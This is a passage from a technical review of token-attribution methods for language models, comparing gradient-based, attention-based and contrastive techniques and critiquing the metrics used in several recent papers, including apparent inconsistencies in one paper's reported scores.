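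### Removing the lowest-scoring tokens

In a second experiment, which did not require labels for the relevant tokens, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checked whether the model could still answer questions about the documents. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B in per cent.

| Method | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 97% removed |
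|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Input×Gradient | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

When half the tokens are removed, the gradient methods are within about 2.5 percentage points of ABO and more than 30 points above equal scoring, so they can identify which half of a document the model does not need. They are far worse at identifying the most important 5%, where accuracy falls to about 10%, compared with 51% for ABO. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

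These results are hard to reconcile with hit ratios barely above what equal scores would give, unless the two tests measure different things. TDD's results suggest that they do, because it had higher hit ratios than the gradient norm in every setting with single-token passwords but did worse in the removal test on all three models once half the tokens were gone. A method can rank tokens fairly well but spread its total score widely, which lowers its hit ratio without changing the order in which tokens are removed.

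The removal test is also biased, because deleting 95% of the tokens leaves fragments, and a method that keeps neighbouring tokens together may leave phrases that the model can still process.

### An irrelevant story before the answer

Pramanik and colleagues proposed HETA because they thought that first-order methods miss too much. It scores token $i$ by combining three quantities:

$$\text{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

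$M_i$ is an estimate of how much information from the token can reach the position that predicts the next word. HETA computes it by following attention weights through the layers and accounting for the size of the value vectors, and the $M_i$ sum to one. $S_i$ is the size of the Hessian for the token's embedding, which HETA estimates with random vectors. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are usually both 0.5.

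HETA differs from the second-order corrections described earlier because its score contains no first-order estimate to correct, and its Hessian part has no sign and does not depend on any particular replacement. The estimator also uses only the token's own block of the Hessian, so it leaves out interactions between tokens. By contrast, $I_i$ measures a finite effect directly and requires running the model once for each token.

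Pramanik and colleagues tested this with 2,000 prompts, each of which joined a story passage to a science passage and a question about the science. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the next sentence states that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves. The question is where photosynthesis takes place. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the tokens in the science passage needed for the answer, and the researchers kept the tokens that both models marked.

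The metric, dependent sentence attribution (DSA), is the share of the score on the marked tokens minus the share on the story. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, and attention rollout, which uses only attention weights, scored between −0.39 and −0.52. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

HETA's DSA results are impossible under the stated definition. The shares across the two passages sum to one, so DSA cannot exceed 1 if no score is negative. A method with large negative scores on the story could exceed this limit, but all three parts of HETA are non-negative. The description of the metric does not mention rescaling. The paper also defines DSA in two ways: the main text counts tokens that the method itself selects as important, while the appendix counts the marked tokens and the whole story. Until someone resolves these problems, it is unclear what the size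 of HETA's advantage means.

The negative scores for integrated gradients fit the appendix's definition, but they don't show that the method favors the story's words. The two sentences in the photosynthesis example have 15 and 13 words. If three science words were marked, assigning all 28 words equal scores would give a DSA of $3/28-15/28=-0.43$. Integrated gradients scored slightly higher than this on all four models, though the real passages vary in length.

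HETA's scores also look inconsistent when its parts are tested separately. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the full method had a DSA of 4.70. The Hessian part alone scored 2.97, the masking part alone scored 2.74, and the two together without $M_i$ scored 1.68. For any one prompt, the DSA of a positive mixture must lie between those of its two parts, because the metric only adds and subtracts shares. The full method should therefore score between 2.74 and 2.97 if the separate parts included $M_i$, and the mixture without $M_i$ should score in that range if they did not. Averaging over prompts can loosen this rule, but 4.70 and 1.68 are both far outside the range.

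The overlap (F1) between the highest-scoring tokens and the marked ones gives a better idea of what the Hessian contributes. Removing the Hessian part ($\beta = 0$) lowered this overlap from 0.89 to 0.82, while removing the masking part ($\gamma = 0$) lowered it to 0.68. In a separate experiment, replacing the Hessian with squared gradients reduced the overlap from 0.89 to 0.81 and nearly halved the running time. Curvature therefore seems to add some information beyond the size of the gradient, but less than masking does.

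Pramanik and colleagues also measured irrelevance instead of assuming it. They replaced a token's contributions to the final position with those from a reference run and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. They counted a token in a method's top ten as misattributed if the fall was below 0.01.

| Method | Rank correlation, GPT-J | Misattributed, GPT-J | Rank correlation, Llama-3.1-70B | Misattributed, Llama-3.1-70B |
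|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 12% | 0.75 | 14% |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 21% | 0.59 | 23% |
| HETA without $M_i$ | 0.53 | 27% | 0.51 | 28% |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 30% | 0.47 | 31% |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 35% | 0.40 | 36% |

About a third of the tokens that gradients ranked in the top ten had almost no measured effect. The rate was nearly the same in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. This is the closest any of these tests comes to comparing depths, and it provides no evidence that more layers put more irrelevant tokens at the top. But it covers only one pair of models, and they differ in much more than depth. Attention rollout, which takes no derivatives, did only slightly better than gradients. Even causal tracing, which ranks tokens by intervening on them, misattributed more than a fifth of its top ten, so which tokens count as irrelevant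 depends partly on the intervention.

### Mistakes on real benchmarks

Artificial prompts make the labels clearer, but developers want to understand ordinary mistakes. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP, a relevance-propagation method described earlier, to errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. They explained the difference between the wrong token's logit and the logit of a token that would have led to a correct answer.

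| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Usable | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

A failure was usable only if it began at one identifiable token and replacing that token corrected it. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the right one's by more than 1, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely under the model. Only about 196 of the 926 failures met these conditions, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that build up gradually.

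The researchers then examined the scores by hand. On every benchmark except MATH, they could suggest a reason for most of the usable failures from the input scores alone. The most common pattern was a low score on a token that should have mattered. In one case, the prompt banned commas, but the smallest model wrote one. The word "commas" did not count against the error in that model, although it did in a larger one. High scores on irrelevant tokens were also common, especially in the coding and agent tasks. The researchers could not explain many of the mathematical errors, even after tracing relevance through the layers.

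Tan and colleagues interpret a high score on an irrelevant token as a sign that the model wrongly gave the token too much weight, while Zhang and colleagues, in the password test, attribute the same pattern to a fault in the attribution method. The model answered the password prompts correctly, which offers some support for the second interpretation. When the model answers incorrectly, either interpretation could be true, and one has to replace the token to find out which.

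As a partial check, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens, and masking about two was enough, on average, to stop the model from giving its wrong answer. This is good evidence that the top tokens matter as a group, but it does not show that each token the team judged irrelevant had an effect.

They also left out the start-of-text token and other special tokens when scaling the scores, since these often score very highly because they act as attention sinks. Leaving them out makes the heat maps easier to read but removes some of the clearest cases of high scores on tokens with no relevant content.

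When they ran larger models on the same IFEval prompts, the scores shifted towards the correct token, especially on the part of the prompt stating the constraint. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But LRP scores are designed to sum roughly to the output they explain, which here is the preference for the wrong token over the correct one. If a larger model prefers the correct one, the total should become negative whatever its reasons. The shift in the constraint's scores is therefore better evidence than the shift in the total.

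### Metrics that depend on the spread of scores

When researchers don't know which tokens are irrelevant, they often remove tokens according to their scores and measure the change in output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that two popular measures of this kind can favour a method simply because its scores are high on average.

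Both measures use scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and sets the rest to zero. Soft-NC removes each embedding with that probability instead. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's predictions before and after the change, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

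If a method gives every token a score of 1, Soft-NS keeps the whole prompt and Soft-NC removes all of it. Both measures then equal 1, the highest possible value for Soft-NS, even though the scores contain no information about which tokens matter.

The correction by Huang and Chan raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.98, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Both methods rank the same token first, but Soft-NS would keep an average of 1.2 tokens for the first and 2.8 for the second. The second set is roughly the first raised to the power 0.22, so the correction makes the two almost identical. Repeating the test with different values of $\pi$ also shows whether a method finds a few tokens that are enough for the answer or a broader set that contributes to it.

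They also propose running each test twice, once letting attention adjust to the changed prompt and once holding it at its original values. If a distractor affects the answer only by drawing attention away from other tokens, removing it will affect the answer in the first version but not the second.

Huang and Chan compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention-based weights. It did well on the corrected Soft-NC, but no method was consistently best on the corrected Soft-NS.

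In a test that places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", Pramanik and colleagues report a Soft-NC of 10.3 for HETA on GPT-J, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. Differences in average scores could explain some of that gap. The paper's Soft-NS results also include 2.31 and −0.12, but the formula above only allows values between 0 and 1, so the results must be on a different scale.

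The hit ratio in the password test has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a method gives each relevant token ten times the score of a distractor token. Squaring all its scores would raise that factor to 100 and the hit ratio at 1,000 tokens from 45% to 89%, without changing the order of any two tokens. Hit ratios therefore can't show whether ABO ranks tokens better than gradients do or just produces more uneven scores. The removal test is better evidence because it depends only on the ranking. ABO's lead in that test appears mainly when very few tokens remain.

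## Why irrelevant tokens receive high scores

A token that looks irrelevant can receive a high score for at least four reasons, one of which is error in the linear approximation. Replacing the token and rerunning the model helps to distinguish between them.

| Cause | Score of a single distractor token | Measured effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Many small scores add up | Low | Small |
| The model uses the token | High | Large |
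| The chosen output is too broad | High for one logit, low for the difference between two | Large for one logit, small for the difference |
| Approximation error | High | Close to zero |

The last row applies only to scores that predict the effect of a replacement, such as Input×Gradient, and so not to the gradient norm.

### Many small scores

Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 distractor tokens that score 0.01 each and 20 relevant tokens that score 0.2 each. The distractors' scores add up to 10 and the relevant tokens' scores add up to 4, so the relevant tokens account for only 29% of the total, even though each one scores 20 times as high as a distractor. For the relevant tokens to account for 90% of the total, each would have to score 4.5, or 450 times as high as a distractor.

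The gradient norm is especially prone to giving irrelevant tokens high scores because it is never negative, so small values cannot cancel. It also measures sensitivity in the steepest direction, and few real token replacements move the embedding that way. In Llama-2-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, a step in a random direction typically changes the output, to first order, by about 1/64 as much as an equally long step along the gradient. An irrelevant token can therefore have a noticeable gradient norm even if hardly any replacement would move its embedding far along the gradient.

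A similar problem occurs when researchers trace a model's output back to documents in its training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) analyzes attribution scores token by token and describes a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant tokens obscure the evidence for a fact. In one of its tests, all but two gradient-based methods had a recall below 0.35, meaning they missed most of the documents they should have found.

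Dilution explains why hit ratios fall as prompts get longer, but it only partly explains the password test results. The hit ratios for Llama-2 imply that the average relevant token had a gradient norm only 1.2 to 2.3 times that of the average distractor, far below the factor of twenty in the example. A few password tokens could still have high scores, because the average for relevant tokens also includes the general instructions. Comparing the password tokens' scores directly with those of the distractors would show whether they do.

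### Tokens that matter to the model

A token can mean little to a reader and still affect the computation. The attention sinks mentioned earlier are the clearest examples. Attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. It can put that weight on a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the output.

Suppose a head gives weight 0.90 to a sink, 0.05 to a relevant token and 0.01 to each of five other tokens. The relevant token has value 1 and the rest have value 0, so the head outputs 0.05. The earlier softmax formula gives the gradient with respect to each attention score.

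| Token | Weight | Gradient of the output | Output after deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | −0.045 | 0.50 |
| Relevant token | 0.05 | +0.0475 | 0 |
| Each other token | 0.01 | −0.0005 | 0.0505 |

The sink's gradient is almost as large as the relevant token's and 90 times as large as any other token's. This reflects a real effect, since deleting the sink would free its attention for the remaining tokens and raise the output tenfold. But if the sink is the first token in the prompt, replacing it with another word might change little, because the new first token could become the sink. Whether the sink counts as irrelevant therefore depends on whether one deletes or replaces it.

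There is little direct evidence about how gradient methods score attention sinks in real prompts. Besides the high early scores along the integrated gradients path, Liu and colleagues found raised scores on early tokens when they took the gradient at the prompt itself. They used their Temperature Scope, which explains the model's confidence, on a prompt of numbers that followed a random walk. They attribute the raised scores to attention sinks but did not intervene on those tokens to check.

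Models may also use punctuation and common words to store a summary of the context, as Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM-Microscope*. They combined each token's internal vectors from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners (such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns.

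To test whether the tokens matter, the researchers removed them from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Removed from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3 | 38.7 |
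| Articles | 39.3 | 37.3 |
| Punctuation | 39.2 | 34.8 |
| Stop words (common function words) | 35.1 | 32.9 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 38.0 | 34.2 |

Removing every stop word can change the meaning of a question, so the last row is the most informative. Accuracy still fell by 2.3 points on MMLU and 4.5 on BABILong, which suggests that the models were using the removed tokens. However, the experiment has no control that removes the same number of other words, so accuracy could have fallen because the text no longer resembled normal writing. Oddly, for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on BABILong, GPT-4o's selective removal lowered accuracy more than removing all stop words and punctuation, although it should have removed fewer tokens. GPT-4o may have made other changes, or differences of this size may be noise.

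The importance of punctuation also varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports interventions on punctuation tokens at different layers. In GPT-2, these tokens were necessary and sufficient for preserving the model's performance at several layers. This was much less true in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma. Whether a high score on a comma is an error could therefore depend on the model.

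Storing context at a comma doesn't necessarily raise the gradient at the comma's embedding. The stored information comes from earlier words, so backpropagation passes its gradient back to those words. The comma's embedding gets credit only to the extent that it affects which information is stored, where later tokens attend to retrieve it, or what the comma itself contributes. Methods that score attention or later internal vectors can credit the comma with everything stored there, which may be why AT2, an attention-based method, gave high scores to punctuation in the password test. Deleting the comma also deletes the stored information, so the measured effect can be much larger than the gradient at the embedding suggests.

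### Models that respond to the wrong words

Sometimes a model bases its answer on words that should not matter, and a method that scores those words highly is correct. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, exposed this behaviour with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest Input×Gradient score for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They also searched over several removal orders to find the shortest input that preserved the prediction.

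The models were task-specific networks from before transformers became standard. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one judged whether a sentence followed from another (SNLI), and one answered questions about an image (VQA). The experiments shortened only the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

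| Dataset | Average words left | Human score, full input (%) | Human score, reduced input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI (sentences that follow) | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The average of 1.5 words covers all SNLI sentences, including those that do not follow. The reduction is designed to keep the models' predictions the same, but people did much worse on the reduced inputs than on the full ones. On most of the tasks, people were close to evenly split when asked to choose between a reduced input and one cut to the same number of words at random.

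Feng and colleagues attribute high scores for irrelevant tokens to the models' overconfidence on inputs that do not contain enough information to answer. They report that the gradient selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search that reran the model without each word, so the linear approximation does not seem to be the main cause. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", even though the paragraph says that two teams practised in different places. Removing it barely changed the model's confidence, so its low score correctly showed that the model was not using the team's name.

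Removing a word can change the scores of the remaining words, so the words that survive reduction are not necessarily those that scored highest in the full sentence. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. Feng and colleagues measured importance by leaving out each word in turn, so the change came from interactions between words, not from the gradient.

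The models behaved more sensibly after further training with an extra term that rewarded uncertainty on reduced inputs. The average SQuAD question then shrank to 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and human scores on the reduced questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not produce these improvements. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall with the extra term.

The effect also seems weaker in BERT, a later transformer model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, applied input reduction to ordinary BERT models, removing the lowest-scoring word at each step. Stop words made up 16% to 24% of what remained, and fewer than 5% of the reduced inputs consisted only of stop words. This shows that reduction does not usually leave only words like "did", though it does not measure whether the remaining words make sense.

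Liu and colleagues give a more recent example with Llama-3.2. In a random walk, a past dip doesn't help predict the direction of the next step. Yet when a series ended with a drop similar to one much earlier, their method gave high scores to the earlier numbers. They conclude that the model had treated a coincidence as a pattern. This is plausible, but the evidence is the scores themselves. To confirm it, one would need to replace the earlier numbers and see whether the prediction changes.

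### The choice of output

A token can also score highly because it affects a different part of the decision from the one the researcher is studying. To predict "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", a model has to favor words that end in "-ing" and words for things dogs do. The word "from" is very important for the first part, but it doesn't help to choose between "barking" and "crying". The gradient of the logit for "barking" combines both parts, so "from" can still score highly.

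Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate them by choosing an alternative word, which they call a foil. They take the gradient of the difference between the target's logit $z_t$ and the foil's logit $z_f$:

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i}(z_t-z_f)$$

The contrastive gradient norm is the length of $g_i^*$, and contrastive Input×Gradient is $x_i\cdot g_i^*$. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The made-up scores below show this.

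| Token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| dog | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| from | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

"From" scores highest in each of the first three columns. The contrast with "crying" highlights "dog", and the contrast with "walking" highlights "stop". The high score for "from" correctly describes its influence on a single logit, so no approximation error is involved.

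Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Here "teenagers" determines which sentence is correct. For each method, they took the position of the highest-ranked deciding word and averaged the reciprocals of these positions, so a score of 1 means a deciding word always came first. They also replaced each embedding with zeros and reran the model to measure the effect.

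| Method | GPT-2, one word | GPT-2, contrast | GPT-Neo, one word | GPT-Neo, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Zeroing the embedding | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Contrast improved every method in both models, though some gains were small. Without contrast, the gradient methods did no better than random scores. In GPT-2, contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the predicted word, as expected if nearby words mainly determine the type of word that comes next.

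Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 would give a higher probability. The students were right 61.4% of the time without help, 64.0% with ordinary Input×Gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. The contrastive scores were significantly better, but the improvement was modest.

Contrastive attribution does not require gradients. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced TDD, one of the methods in the password test. TDD compares the probabilities of a target word and an alternative at every position in the prompt, then scores each token by its contribution to the difference. It needs only one forward pass. But the probabilities in the middle of a prompt are predictions of the next token there, so they may be a poor guide to the final answer.

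Explaining a log-probability instead of a logit already includes a contrast. If $p_t$ is the probability of the target word, then

$$\nabla\log p_t = (1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t-\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\nabla z_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares the target with the other words, weighted by how likely they are. It is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log[p_t/(1-p_t)]$. The factor $1-p_t$ makes the gradient small when the target's probability is close to 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that this lowers the scores of useful tokens when researchers trace facts to training data, and uses log-odds to restore them.

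If the answer is one token long, the factor is the same for every prompt token and doesn't affect their ranking, but it can affect the ranking for longer answers. Suppose a model copies a password with probability 0.99, then writes a filler word with probability 0.5. In the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, the factor is 0.01 for the password and 0.5 for the filler word. The filler word therefore gets fifty times the weight of the password, and the scores mostly reflect how prompt tokens affect the filler word.

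The choice of output probably doesn't explain the low hit ratios in the password test, where the answer was a single token. The words that indicate what type of answer should come next are mostly in the question at the end of the prompt. The question counts as relevant in this test, so high scores on these words would raise the hit ratio.

### Errors in the approximation

An approximation error can put an irrelevant token at the top of a ranking. For example, removing the first token does not change the output of the earlier function $x_2-3x_1(1-x_1)x_2$. But when both tokens are present, the gradient is 3 for the first token and 1 for the second, so Input×Gradient scores the irrelevant token three times as high as the one that determines the output.

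Wang and colleagues showed that trained networks can be deliberately altered so that irrelevant tokens receive high scores. They changed BERT classifiers so that the gradients pointed to stop words, while the predicted sentiment stayed the same for 99% of texts. A stop word had the highest Input×Gradient score in 14% of texts before the change and 97% after it. With integrated gradients, a stop word scored highest in 10% of texts both before and after, but the figure after the change rose to 47% when they also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

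The gradients changed without a matching change in the effects of real replacements. When Wang and colleagues used the gradient to choose which words to swap, they tended to pick stop words and needed more swaps to change the prediction. The mismatch also occurred in a recurrent network with only two layers, where the share of texts in which a stop word scored highest rose from 1% to 71%.

These models were built to mislead, so they show that irrelevant tokens can score highly, but not how often they do. In the unaltered BERT models, stop words received 21% to 24% of the total score on sentiment, inference and question-answering tasks. Stop words often make up a third or more of English text, so this is probably less than they would receive if every token scored equally.

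Yin and Neubig's results give a more natural comparison. Input×Gradient is the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing an embedding, so any difference between the two methods' results comes from the approximation. For contrastive explanations of GPT-Neo, zeroing scored 0.71, while Input×Gradient scored 0.59, the same as random scores. The approximation therefore seems to have moved other words ahead of the deciding ones.

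In GPT-2, zeroing and Input×Gradient had almost equal overall scores, at 0.65 and 0.64. Zeroing scored 0.68 when the model chose the grammatical word and 0.55 when it chose the wrong one, while Input×Gradient scored 0.64 in both cases. The model probably used the deciding word less when it made a grammatical mistake, and only the zeroing scores reflect this.

The comparison doesn't support a simple link with depth. Yin and Neubig describe their GPT-2 as the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which has 48 layers, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo has 32, yet the gap was larger in GPT-Neo. However, this is only one pair of models, and the test measures whether the rankings agree with grammar, not how far each token's estimate is from its measured effect.

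Two results described earlier also suggest that approximation error contributes to the high scores, but neither is conclusive. Pramanik and colleagues found high-scoring tokens with almost no effect, but the change they made was not the one whose effect a gradient at the embedding predicts. Zhao and colleagues compared estimated and actual effects for the same change, but the tokens that the gradient ranked too highly may still have had moderate effects.

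To isolate approximation error, one would compare the estimate and the effect of the same replacement for each token:

1. Choose a replacement for each token that keeps the prompt the same length.
2. Compute the first-order estimate of its effect.
3. Make the same replacement, run the model again and measure the change in the same output.
4. Select the tokens with almost no measured effect and check how many have large estimates.

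If the distractors have large estimated effects but small measured ones, their high scores come from approximation error. If their measured effects are also large, the model is using them. If both effects are small for each distractor, the low hit ratio comes from adding up many small scores. Repeating the test with a difference between two logits would show how much the result depends on the choice of output.

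The test is practical for a single prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines a similar measure, the leave-one-out effect, as the drop in a response's log-probability after removing one part of the context. Measuring it for every part takes one forward pass per part, plus one for the full context. If each token is a part, a 1,000-token prompt would need 1,001 passes. If the prompt has 50 sentences, removing whole sentences instead would take 51 passes, but each measured effect would then include interactions between the words in a sentence.

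*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that averages, over many perturbations, the squared difference between the actual change in output and the change an explanation predicts. A few large errors on relevant tokens could dominate this average, so it can hide how accurate the estimates for distractors are. Reporting the errors separately for tokens with and without a measured effect is more informative.

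A test at the embedding cannot show whether errors grow with depth within one model, because the gradient there always passes through every layer. Testing this requires comparing replacements in different layers, as suggested earlier.
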